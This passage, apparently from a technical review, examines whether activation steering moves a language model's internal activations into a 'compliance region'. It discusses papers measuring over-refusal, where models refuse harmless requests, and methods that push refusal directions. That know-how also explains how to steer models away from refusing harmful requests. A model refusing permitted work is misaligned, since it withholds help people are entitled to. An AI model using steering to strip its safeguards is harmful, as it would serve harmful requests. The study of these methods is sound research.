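Curves based on this formula explained at least 96% of the variation in measured utility in every setting. This close fit supports the explanation less than it seems to, because the formula has several adjustable parameters on each side of zero and could fit many curves that peak near zero and then decline. Xu and colleagues also assumed that stronger steering takes activations further from their usual range, without measuring the distance. Their experiments are good evidence that strong steering lowers output quality, but they do not establish that it does so by moving activations off-distribution.

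Overshoot becomes more likely when researchers steer at several layers, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Suppose a researcher adds v to A after two consecutive layers, with α = 1 each time, and the second layer doesn't counteract the first addition. The first addition moves A into the compliance region, but the second addition moves it on to (−4, 0), at a distance of 4.

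### In-distribution steering

One remedy is to let the region set the strength. For each activation, Vogels and colleagues choose the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside an ellipse fitted to examples of the target behaviour. This means solving a quadratic equation. If μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the examples and r is the radius, the steered activation is on the edge of the ellipse when

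aα² + bα + c = 0

a = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

b = 2vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

c = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − r²

The method uses the larger solution. For A, a = 16, b = −32 and c is about 10, which gives α = 1.61 and moves A to (−2.45, 0). For B, α = 2.36, which moves it to the same point. For C, the equation has no solution because the line misses the ellipse. The method then uses α = −b/2a, which brings the activation as close to the ellipse's centre as the line allows. This gives α = 1 and moves C to (0, 2), which is still outside the ellipse.

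A and B both end up on the edge of the ellipse furthest from refusal, whereas MERA's formula would put them at its centre. But applying the same rule again at the next layer would add nothing, because neither activation could go any further, and this protects against the accumulation that made A overshoot.

Vogels and colleagues fitted the ellipse to activations at the last token of prompts on which the model showed the target behaviour without steering, and set the radius to include 95% of these examples. Because distances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, they first reduced the activations to a few main directions of variation, which kept 40% of the variance. The ellipse therefore cannot show whether steering moves an activation outside the region along the discarded directions, which hold the other 60%. They also applied the ellipse to the tokens of the reply, whose activations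 might differ from those at the end of a prompt even without steering.

The tests of in-distribution steering used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven of the tests required a one-token answer, and covered spam detection, general knowledge and behaviours such as hallucination and refusal. The score was the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected. If steering did more harm than good, the score was instead negative, equal in size to the share of good answers that it spoiled. Averaged over the six models, in-distribution steering scored 0.38 and MERA 0.32, while fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20. But on the multiple-choice questions about refusal, in-distribution steering ranked third of the four.

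The researchers also tested longer replies. In-distribution steering averaged 0.52 on questions about short-term rewards, compared with 0.05 and 0.09 for the fixed strengths. It did little better than a fixed strength on open-ended refusal, which they tested with harmful requests.

Some of in-distribution steering's advantage probably came from steering harder rather than from adapting to each activation. On the questions about short-term rewards, the strength in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over all layers and tokens, was 0.33 with in-distribution steering and 0.08 with a fixed strength of 1. Raising the fixed strength to 1.5 increased that model's score from 0.02 to 0.22, the same as with in-distribution steering. A fairer comparison would have tuned the fixed strength for each model and task.

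In a further test on Gemma-2-2B, a larger ellipse gave slightly better steering. This suggests that an activation just outside the fitted ellipse may still lead to the target behaviour.

### Sideways misses

No steering strength can make C match the compliant examples, because C differs from them in an entry that the steering vector does not change. How a researcher should respond depends on what that entry represents.

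If the second entry is part of what makes the model refuse, v is an incomplete steering vector, and a vector of (−4, −2) would move C to (0, 0). But if the second entry reflects the subject of the question, that vector could change the subject the model represents, for example from Python to something else. The model might also comply from (0, 2), in which case the ellipse wrongly excludes that point, perhaps because the examples did not include any questions on C's subject.

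Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, address the first possibility by using several steering vectors. They separately cluster the examples with and without the target behaviour, then pair the clusters so that the vectors joining them point in similar directions. For each new activation, they use either the vector most closely aligned with it or the one belonging to the nearest cluster.

They applied this to the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, and not to the residual stream. In one head of Llama 2, a single shift moved the activations of untruthful answers in among the truthful ones, but the shifted activations covered only part of the area the truthful ones occupied. With two clusters, they covered more of it. Other heads showed the same difference, though the researchers had picked the heads where clustering helped most.

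A shift that covers only part of the target area can produce an unwanted version of the target behaviour. A model can be truthful by answering correctly, by hedging or by saying "I have no comment". Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that a single shift tends to push a chat model into refusing, because chat models refuse readily. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. SEA, an earlier method, applies the same projection to every activation, keeping the components associated with truthful examples and removing those associated with untruthful ones.

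| Method | Truthful answers | Uninformative answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.7% | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| Single shift | 95.7% | 45.1% | 30.6% |
| Clusters, vector chosen by alignment | 92.9% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| SEA | 98.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% |

The paper says refusals rose with the single shift, but they fell by about six percentage points. Uninformative answers increased, so the additional ones must have been uninformative in some way other than refusing. In Llama 3 8B, the single shift nearly eliminated refusals, from 18.7% to 0.3%, while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. Anyone who measured over-refusal only by counting refusals would mistake this failure for a success.

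Clustering, which chooses the vector by alignment, improved the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 34% over six models, compared with 16% for the single shift. But SEA, which like the single shift applies the same operation to every activation, scored higher than clustering on two of the models. So some of the single shift's problems may come from the operation itself rather than from using it on every activation.

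### Steering along a curve

A straight line may be the wrong path for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week.

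A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across this loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced, the line's midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's average lies. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared it with the straight line. They replaced the model's activation with points along each path and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

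Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday on the way to Friday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that were not next to each other, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. For weekdays, the answer probabilities deviated from those the model produces without steering by 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the curve did better by a factor of 2.8 on average.

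They then reversed the experiment by choosing a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. In all four tasks, the resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line, although the match was fairly loose in the task about ages. Steering along the curve also worked better than steering along a straight line for grids of words that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small network that predicted video frames of a car in a valley. With straight-line steering, the car looked blurred or its position between the two endpoints was ambiguous.

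Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal, and their results may not carry over to it. During steering, the later layers receive only the final activation, not the points on the way to it. The two paths in these experiments began and ended at the same places, so the curve helped only in between. Following a curve could help with over-refusal if moderate steering left activations in an unnatural area between refusal and compliance. But fitting the curve there would require examples of intermediate behaviour, such as partial refusals, and these may not form an orderly sequence as the days of the week do.

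Replacing an activation with a point on a curve also discards information about the particular prompt. This loss matters little when the model only has to name a day, but the answer to the Python question depends on what the user wanted to stop.

### Similar replies from different places

Steering vectors that point in different directions often have the same effect, which should be rare if only a small part of activation space leads to compliance. Kazei found three directions for refusal in Qwen, using a linear classifier, a feature from a sparse autoencoder and a direct search for the vector that best produced refusal openings. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so moving an activation the same distance along any two of them would give end points 0.85 to 1.3 times that distance apart. At sufficient strength, all three still produced much the same mix of refusals and answers.

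All three directions made the model likely to begin with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". With each direction, the model then completely refused about a third of the questions it had previously answered wrongly. Forcing it to begin with those words, without any steering, had about the same result. Joad and colleagues give a related explanation for the similar effects of their 11 directions, suggesting that the directions share a core set of refusal features.

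The two-entry example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose only the first entry determines whether the model complies. Steering A by (−4, 2) moves it to (0, 2), and steering it by (−4, −2) moves it to (0, −2). The two vectors are 53 degrees apart, and the model complies in both cases. But each steered activation is at a distance of 4 from the compliant average, well outside the ellipse, and a researcher who saw only the replies could not know this.

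## Testing whether steered activations fall inside the region

A researcher who wants to know whether steering reached a region has to compare the steered activations with compliant ones. The easiest comparison is between averages, but it can't fail when the steering vector is a difference in means. If steering adds μ_compliant − μ_refused to each of n refused activations, their new average is

(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ + μ_compliant − μ_refused) = μ_refused + μ_compliant − μ_refused = μ_compliant

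The averages would match for any two groups of prompts, even groups picked at random, so a match is not evidence that steering reached a compliance region.

### Matching averages in a plot

The same arithmetic can make a plot look like convincing evidence that steering reaches the region. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots activations along the line through the two groups' averages and shows steering shift one group until its average matches the other's. The two groups have similar distributions along this line, so they must overlap after the shift. The paper uses the plot to make a different and sounder point, that steering works more reliably when the groups are well separated before steering.

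This kind of plot leaves out every direction perpendicular to the line. In the two-entry example from the previous section, activation C would look well inside the ellipse, although it actually lies outside, to one side.

Steered activations can also have the right average but the wrong spread. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares whole sets of activations using the earth mover's distance. This is the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other, when the points are paired to make that average as small as possible. If two compliant activations are at −1 and 1 on a line and two steered ones are both at 0, the averages match but the earth mover's distance is 1.

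Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with each other as a baseline. Activations changed by three common methods, including one that uses a mean difference, differed from natural activations by more than this baseline, even though such methods often change behaviour as intended.

An activation can fall outside the natural region even when each of its components has a value that occurs naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Steering that sets one component to a typical value can also leave the region, because that value may never occur alongside the rest of the activation.

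### The landing test

A fair test defines the region without using any steered activations, then counts how many of them fall inside it:

1. Divide the requests into separate sets for computing the steering vector, fitting the region, setting the threshold and testing.
2. Fit the region to unsteered activations from which the model complied.
3. Set the threshold so that 95% of held-out compliant activations pass.
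4. Steer the model on new requests that it refuses, and record which activations pass.
5. Shift the same unsteered activations by random vectors of equal length, and count again.
6. Repeat the count at later layers and later tokens, with a region fitted at each.

If a test uses the same compliant examples to compute the steering vector and to fit the region, steering pushes activations toward the exact centre of the fitted region, which reflects any accidental features of those examples. The measured share of steered activations that land inside the region is then likely to be too high.

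The threshold needs to be set on held-out examples because an ellipsoid fits the data used to estimate it more closely than new data. Suppose a researcher fits one to 100 activations drawn from a normal distribution in 50 dimensions. A radius that includes 95% of those activations would include only about 4% of new ones from the same distribution. Nearly all steered activations would then fall outside the ellipsoid too, however good the steering was.

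*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses held-out activations in a similar way, to judge whether a prompt is unfamiliar before steering. It scores the prompt's activation and finds the share of held-out reference activations with lower scores. The method weakens the steering when that share is above a set limit and turns it off when the share is 100%. The same calculation can test whether a steered activation lands inside the region, using distance from the region's centre as the score. The activation passes if no more than 95% of held-out compliant activations are closer to the centre.

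### Reading a landing rate

Suppose a researcher runs this test on 200 harmless requests that a model refused, recording one activation for each, and gets the following results (invented for this example).

| Activations | Inside the region | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out compliant, unsteered | 190 of 200 | 95% | Set by the threshold |
| Refused, then steered | 140 of 200 | 70% | 64% to 76% |
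| Refused, then shifted at random | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6% to 14% |

The interval for the steered activations comes from

0.70 ± 1.96 √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.70 ± 0.064

Steering moved about seven in ten of these activations into the fitted region. Even the top of the interval, 76%, is well below the 95% of compliant activations that fall inside the region. The direction of the steering vector matters, because random shifts of the same length rarely moved activations there.

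The researcher also needs to know how many activations were inside the region before steering. If 130 of the 200 activations from refused requests were already inside, the region would hardly distinguish refusal from compliance, and having 140 inside after steering would be a poor result. Reporting each request separately would show this, and also whether the 60 activations that ended outside the region overshot it, stopped short or went to one side.

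A steered activation can fall outside the region without affecting the reply. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless to a computation if it does not alter the result. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a change δ is harmless when Wδ = 0, because W(h + δ) = Wh. Some of the 60 activations outside the region could differ from compliant ones only by harmless changes.

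The interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled, not for the choice of region, layer or steering strength. It also assumes that the 200 activations are independent. If they came from ten tokens in each of 20 replies, and the tokens in a reply always fell inside or outside the region together, the effective sample size would be 20 and the interval would run from 50% to 90%.

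Few researchers will have 200 such requests. With 40, a landing rate of 70% has an interval of 56% to 84%.

A landing rate also doesn't measure where in the region the activations land. If steered activations were distributed like compliant ones, about half would be closer to the centre than the median compliant activation. But the in-distribution steering of Vogels and colleagues puts activations on the edge of the ellipse whenever the steering line crosses it, so its landing rate at the steered layer could be very high even if no activation were closer to the centre than that median. Because the method uses the ellipse to choose the steering strength, landing there is not independent evidence that the steering worked.

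Random shifts are a weak control when the test uses Mahalanobis distance. A random vector spreads its length over thousands of directions, including many in which compliant activations hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance weights movement in those directions heavily. A stronger control would be the difference between the average activations of two unrelated groups of prompts, rescaled to the length of the steering vector. If this shift moved activations into the region nearly as often as steering did, the region would probably be too broad.

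### Later layers and later tokens

When steering adds a vector once, at one layer, a researcher can calculate the steered activation at that layer without running the rest of the model. Whether it falls inside the region depends on the vector and the region, so the researcher has to examine later layers to see how the model responds.

Each later layer needs its own region, because the length and typical directions of activations change from layer to layer. Suppose 70% of steered activations fall inside the region at the steered layer and 85% do so a few layers later. The later layers would seem to be moving more activations into the compliance region. If the rate fell to 30% instead, something would be undoing the steering, perhaps information that attention brings in from the unsteered token "kill". Norm growth, which separated natural from synthetic activations in the tests by Finlayson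 and colleagues, would be a useful extra check.

Landing at tokens in the reply is weaker evidence, because activations there also reflect the words already written.

One control gives the model the same request and partial answer without steering. If its activations fall inside the region as often as the steered model's do, the words of the answer are enough to explain the result. If they fall inside less often, steering contributes something beyond the words. This control only applies after the first word of the reply, so it cannot replace a test at the last template marker.

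### What each measure misses

The signed margin, w · h + b, is positive on the compliant side of a plane. Adding αv changes the margin by α(w · v), so if w · v is positive, a large enough α moves every activation to that side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes one method that moves misaligned activations to a target position past the classifier's boundary, and another that reflects them across it, so that a margin of −3 becomes 3. A test that uses the same boundary would give a landing rate of 100% for activations that began on the wrong side. The test should therefore use a boundary that was not used for steering.

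Cosine similarity ignores length, so an activation can be far too long and still match the compliant average perfectly.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, use cosine similarity to choose a refusal direction without reading the model's replies, because phrase searches can miss unusual refusals. For each candidate direction, they calculate

S = cos(ā₊, b̄) + cos(ā, b̄₋)

Here ā and b̄ are the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts without steering, ā₊ is the average for harmless prompts steered towards refusal, and b̄₋ is the average for harmful prompts steered away from it. A high S means that each group's steered average resembles the other group's unsteered average. Siu and colleagues measure S in the 10% of layers where the two unsteered groups are least alike, and choose the direction with the highest S.

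The directions chosen using S steered about as well as those chosen by checking replies, which is evidence that resemblance between activations can predict behaviour well enough to rank directions. It is weaker evidence that steered activations fall inside the region, because S compares averages and the candidate directions are themselves differences in means. The researchers measured S at selected layers and at the first output token, where a match is less certain than at the layer and token that supplied the vector. Measured there, both averages would have matched almost automatically.

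Siu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless activations in Gemma-2-27B were abnormally similar even before steering, so a high cosine similarity after steering would mean little for that model without the earlier value for comparison. They preferred cosine to distance partly because distance penalizes differences in how strongly the model expresses a behaviour. That is reasonable when choosing a steering direction, but a test of whether steered activations fall inside the region has to detect steering that has gone too far.

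Mahalanobis distance detects overshoot, but the shape of the ellipsoid is unreliable when it is estimated from few examples in many dimensions. Calibrating the threshold on held-out activations corrects the pass rate for compliant activations but not the ellipsoid's shape.

Using this distance also makes the exact centre count as the best fit, which is misleading in many dimensions. Suppose compliant activations vary independently in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. About 95% of them are between 30 and 33 units from the average, and practically none are close to it. Steering could move an activation all the way to the centre of a group, where it would have a distance of 0 and pass easily, although no ordinary prompt produces anything like it. A lower limit on distance, also set from held-out activations, would detect this.

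Measuring distance to the nearest compliant examples works better than Mahalanobis distance when the examples form several groups. If half the examples are near −3 on a line and half are near 3, their average is 0, which is far from every example but has a Mahalanobis distance of 0. A nearest-neighbour test would reject that point. But in the 1,000-dimensional case it would accept the average, because natural activations are typically about 45 units from one another and only about 32 from their average. The test can also wrongly reject a steered activation that is inside the region if the examples include no request on the same subject.

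A classifier trained to distinguish steered activations from natural compliant ones can detect differences that no single distance captures. An AUROC close to 0.5 on new requests means the classifier found no difference. A linear classifier is a poor choice because it relies mainly on differences between averages, which steering by a difference in means has already removed. If the steered activations had the right average but twice the spread, a linear classifier would score about 0.5, while one that could use distance from the centre would do much better.

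Unless researchers match the requests by subject, a more flexible classifier may separate the two groups by subject. Even with matched requests, a high AUROC would show only that the activations differ, and the difference might not affect the reply.

No single measure is enough, so it is reasonable to combine a distance with upper and lower limits, a nearest-neighbour check for gaps between groups, and a flexible classifier with matched requests.

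### Comparing steered activations with success and failure

In robot control, success and failure are easier to judge than compliance. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that turn camera images, and usually written instructions, into robot movements. They used a conceptor that keeps directions typical of successful attempts at a task and suppresses those typical of failed ones.

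They then compared the steered activations with unsteered ones from successful and failed attempts. On a plot of two directions, they drew ellipses at two standard deviations around the successes and the failures. The averages of the steered activations moved towards the success average and away from the failure average. Over the course of a task, steered attempts that succeeded stayed close to the success average, while those that failed moved only part of the way towards it or returned to the path typical of failure.

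Separating the steered activations by outcome is a useful addition to a landing test. But the plot shows only the two directions that best separated success from failure, so it leaves out most of the ways activations could miss the region, as does a plot along the difference in means. An ellipse at two standard deviations is also stricter than a 95% threshold, since it contains only about 86% of a two-dimensional normal distribution.

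The match with outcomes over time may also have a simpler explanation. A robot's activations depend on what its camera shows, so once the robot has dropped a mug, its activations may resemble those from other failures regardless of how steering changed them.

Miao and colleagues' random control is a good example to follow when steering does more than add a vector. A conceptor rescales each of its main directions by a different factor, so their control kept the factors and randomized the directions. The table gives the average change in task success, in percentage points, for two sets of simulated tasks.

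| Steering | Seven kitchen tasks, GR00T N1.5 | 26 tabletop tasks, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor from successes and failures | +16 | +22 |
| Adding a mean difference | +3 | +10 |
| Conceptor with random directions | −2 | −3 |

The results with random conceptors show that rescaling activations is not enough and that the choice of directions matters. These results measure how often steering succeeds, but researchers could use the same control when counting how many steered activations fall inside the region. They would then know whether a conceptor brings activations into the region because of its directions or simply because it shrinks them.

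### Whether a steered activation has to match a prompt's

A stricter test would require a steered activation to exactly match one that some prompt produces, rather than only fall inside the region. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, the probability of an exact match is zero.

Prompts are made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it is possible to list them all, even if the list never ends. They can therefore reach only separate points in a continuous activation space. This makes a match unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a steering vector might happen to lead from one of these points to another. For any two prompts, Mishra and colleagues define

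g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

Here Θ is the model's parameters, r′ is the natural activation from one prompt, and r is the activation from the other prompt just before the model adds the steering vector v. The values of r′, r and v all depend on Θ, and g is zero only if the steered activation matches the natural one.

The proof assumes that the model uses certain smooth functions. These make g real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which g is not zero. A model with randomly chosen initial parameters therefore has zero probability of producing a match for that pair of prompts. Because the prompts can be listed, the probabilities for all pairs also add up to zero.

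The extension to trained models relies on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that ordinary training preserves the property. The theorem covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Even if someone designed a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

A steered activation can still fall inside a compliance region even if no prompt produces it, because a region with volume contains infinitely many such activations. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it.

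Ordinary compliant activations would also fail the exact-match standard if they had to match the examples that define the region. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so the activation from a new request will almost surely not match any of those examples exactly. The landing test's threshold allows activations that are only nearby, so 95% of ordinary compliant activations pass. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

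Their experiments offer some evidence about it. In the first, they used a method that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. They tested ten prompts each for refusal steering and persona steering, in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The method recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones.

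When Mishra and colleagues chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the usual unsteered reply. In those cases, the steered activation was closer to its own starting point than to the alternatives the search tried. That does not show that it stayed on the refusing side of a boundary. If a prompt's wording accounts for most of the distance between activations, steering could move the Python question into the compliance region and still leave it closest to its own unsteered activation. A nearest-neighbour test should therefore measure distance to compliant examples, not just find the nearest natural activation.

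In the second experiment, the researchers looked for a longer prompt that would reproduce the steered activations. They placed between 1 and 64 example exchanges before a request and compared the resulting activations with the steered ones at matching tokens. With more examples, the activations moved further from the steered ones, even as the model's behaviour became more like its behaviour under steering.

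Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering work differently inside the model. That is plausible, but a long series of examples also changes activations in ways unrelated to compliance, so the total distance could grow even if both methods reached the same region. Testing both sets of activations against one fitted region would help distinguish these possibilities.

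## Whether entering the region causes compliance

To relate landing rates to compliance rates, a researcher has to record, for each request, whether the activations landed in the region and whether the reply complied, then count each combination. Suppose a researcher steers a model on 200 harmless requests that it would otherwise refuse, and gets these results (invented for this example).

| | Model answered | Model did not answer | Total |
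|---|---|---|---|
| Activation landed in the region | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Activation missed the region | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model answered 120 of 150 requests (80%) when the activation landed and 20 of 50 (40%) when it missed. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.077

so the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 55 percentage points, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

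The totals alone would not show whether landing in the region is related to compliance. With a landing rate of 75% and a compliance rate of 70%, about 105 requests would both land in the region and be answered even if the two were unrelated.

The model refused 30 requests that landed in the fitted region, perhaps because the region is too broad or because something else in the context, such as the unsteered token "kill", caused the refusals. It answered 20 that landed outside the region, perhaps because the region is too narrow or because steering also works in some other way.

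### Why the gap is only a correlation

Some requests are easier to steer than others. Suppose the model refuses 150 of the 200 requests only mildly, meaning it sometimes answers them without steering, and refuses the other 50 every time. The same results could then break down as follows.

| | Answered after landing | Answered after missing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mildly refused requests | 117 of 135 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
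| 50 firmly refused requests | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

These counts add up exactly to those in the first table, but landing in the region makes no difference within either group. The 40-point gap appears because mildly refused requests both land in the region and get answered more often. The researcher could separate the groups before steering by sampling about 20 unsteered replies to each request.

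Pooling results from several steering strengths can cause the same problem. Weak steering may leave activations short of the region and the model still refusing, while very strong steering may overshoot the region and produce gibberish. Landing in the region would then correlate with answering even if steering strength explained both.

### Comparisons that separate landing from its causes

One remedy is to keep the request and the size of the push fixed and change only the direction. In the earlier example, the refused activation A is at (4, 0), and the ellipse around the compliant average (0, 0) has a radius of 2.45 in Mahalanobis distance. A push of 4 units straight towards the average moves A to (0, 0), inside the ellipse. A push of the same length at an angle of 30 degrees to the first moves A to about (0.54, 2), which is past the halfway plane but outside the ellipse, at a Mahalanobis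 distance of 4.04. If the model answers equally often from both places, entering the ellipse is not what makes it answer.

A simpler version of this control uses random changes of equal size. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), setting 250 features of Gemma 2 9B to their average values for one category of refused prompts made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. Another set of features, for a second category, produced 7 refusals. Equal-sized changes to random features produced none in 150 trials, so the size of the change can't explain the refusals. But the model still answered most of the questions, and without a landing test we can't tell whether the activations for those questions missed a refusal region or entered it without effect.

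A second remedy is to reach the region by different operations, such as adding a vector, setting a component or replacing the whole activation. Two operations that produce the same activation in the same context must lead to the same replies, so the test is informative only when they produce activations in different parts of the region. If the model complies in all of these cases, and doesn't comply when the same operations produce activations outside the region, the region explains the result better than any one operation does.

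Experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues come closer to this, though they used questions about topics such as weekdays rather than refusals. They replaced activations with points on a fitted curve, and the distance between two points on the curve matched the distance between the resulting answer probabilities. Position in activation space therefore predicted behaviour on these questions in some detail.

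### Separation and causal effect

It is tempting to skip these comparisons when refused and answered requests form clearly separate groups. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found some support for this. They measured separation by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of examples with and without a behaviour, and V₊ and V₋ are the two groups' total variances, summed over all entries. In the two-entry example, the averages are 4 apart. The compliant group has standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, which give a total variance of 1.25. The refused group has standard deviations of 2 and 1, which give 5. The ratio is therefore 4² / (1.25 + 5), or about 2.6.

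Bhattarai and Alhanai compared this ratio with steerability in six models, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength. The correlation was 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, when the ratio was high, the steering vector pointed close to that direction. Separation may therefore predict success because it indicates that the vector points close to the true direction.

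*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours between the separation of the two groups and how strongly steered replies expressed the behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, because this paper measured separation as the distance between the groups' averages and did not account for the spread of the activations. Doubling every activation would double that distance but leave the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions and did not test whether the models still wrote fluently.

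Steering along a direction may have little effect on behaviour even if the direction separates new prompts well. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction that distinguished prompts about realized outcomes from prompts about outcomes that existed only on paper, including newly generated prompts. Steering along it barely changed the model's risk-taking, with a median change of zero, and reversing the direction did not cleanly reverse the effect. Steering did disrupt the format of the replies. At one strength, about a third of them did not contain exactly the two whole numbers the task required.

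Rumbelow found that the layers where exemplar partitioning best separated harmful from benign prompts were not the layers where intervention changed refusal behaviour most. This is a reason to choose the layer for a compliance region by a causal test, since the layer with the clearest clusters may be one where the model represents the difference between harmful and benign prompts without using it to determine its reply.

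### Steering into a language basin

In the most direct test of whether reaching a region changes behaviour, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia and added the resulting steering vector after layer 16.

If steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, it should fail when it stops short of the new basin or passes it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore kept the direction fixed and set the strength separately for each token:

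1. Move along the steering direction and measure how fast the output of the later layers changes.
2. Find the basin that contains the unsteered activation.
3. Choose the strength that puts the activation at the deepest point of another basin in the steered direction, up to a maximum strength.
4. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, leave the activation alone, since the output is often Chinese already.
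5. If there is no other basin either way, use a fixed strength.

The last rule applied to fewer than 0.5% of tokens. Finlayson and colleagues compared this adaptive method with the plain difference in means, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 other activations, and with an oracle. The oracle tried different strengths on each test token and kept the best one, so it gives an upper limit for steering along this direction.

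They tested each method on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and 10,000 tokens from other web pages. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or from another language. In the remaining cases, it was a neutral token such as punctuation.

| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
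|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed strength | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive strength | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On Wikipedia, adaptive steering produced 0.63 percentage points fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned strength, closing about 9% of the gap to the oracle. On other web text, the reduction was 1.57 points, or about 37% of the gap. The paper's headline figure of a 19% reduction is this 1.57-point drop divided by the tuned strength's rate of 8.18%. All these differences were statistically significant, but the Wikipedia gain was small.

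The gains are small, but they support a causal role for basins. The adaptive method chose its strengths from the response of the later layers, without checking whether the next token was Chinese, whereas the researchers tuned the fixed strength on that outcome. Both methods used the same direction, so a better direction can't explain the difference. The basins predicted how strongly to steer, and the prediction held up best on unfamiliar text, where tuning the fixed strength on Wikipedia helped less.

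Further controls would make the case stronger, because the adaptive method also varies the steering strength from token to token and leaves some tokens alone, and either of these might help regardless of basins. Researchers could shuffle the adaptive strengths among the tokens, which would keep the same strengths but break their connection with the basins. They could also set the strength in proportion to the length of each activation vector. If either control worked as well as the adaptive method, the basins would not be needed to explain the gain.

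Landing in the basin also did not guarantee a Chinese token. Fewer than 50 of the 10,000 Wikipedia tokens lacked another basin, but 1,055 still led to non-Chinese output. The limit on steering strength and the tokens left unsteered may explain some of these failures. The oracle failed on only 443 tokens, mostly parts of words, so a different strength would have worked for about 600 of the tokens on which the adaptive strength failed. The deepest point of a basin is apparently not always the best target.

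Compliance is a harder case because it depends on the whole reply. The maps of the refusal and compliance basins cover only two requests, and Finlayson and colleagues did not use them to set steering strength across a test set. In a comparable experiment, researchers would take several hundred harmless requests that a model refuses, set the steering strength for each request to reach the compliance basin, and compare the full replies with those from one tuned strength used for every request.

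### A pilot on refusal

Xu tested steering in the other direction, from compliance with harmful requests to refusal, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The steering vector was the average activation for harmful requests the model refused minus the average for those it answered. At the strength with the best trade-off, steering blocked 11 of 14 harmful replies and left all 50 benign replies intact.

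Steering succeeded on 11 of 14 requests, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 52% to 92%. The perfect result on benign requests is compatible with steering spoiling the responses to up to about 7% of such requests. Xu also chose the best strength using the same 14 requests, which tends to inflate the measured success rate.

Of the 11 replies that the stronger push blocked, nine became refusals and two became neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. A push a third as strong blocked ten replies, all of which became refusals, and left four unchanged.

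Xu had already fitted reference regions to refused and answered examples, but reported only how the replies changed, not the positions of the steered activations. The results therefore fill in only the bottom row of a landing table. They show that the steering vector affected behaviour, but not whether the activations entered the refusal region, stopped short of it or passed it.

### How steering acts on later layers

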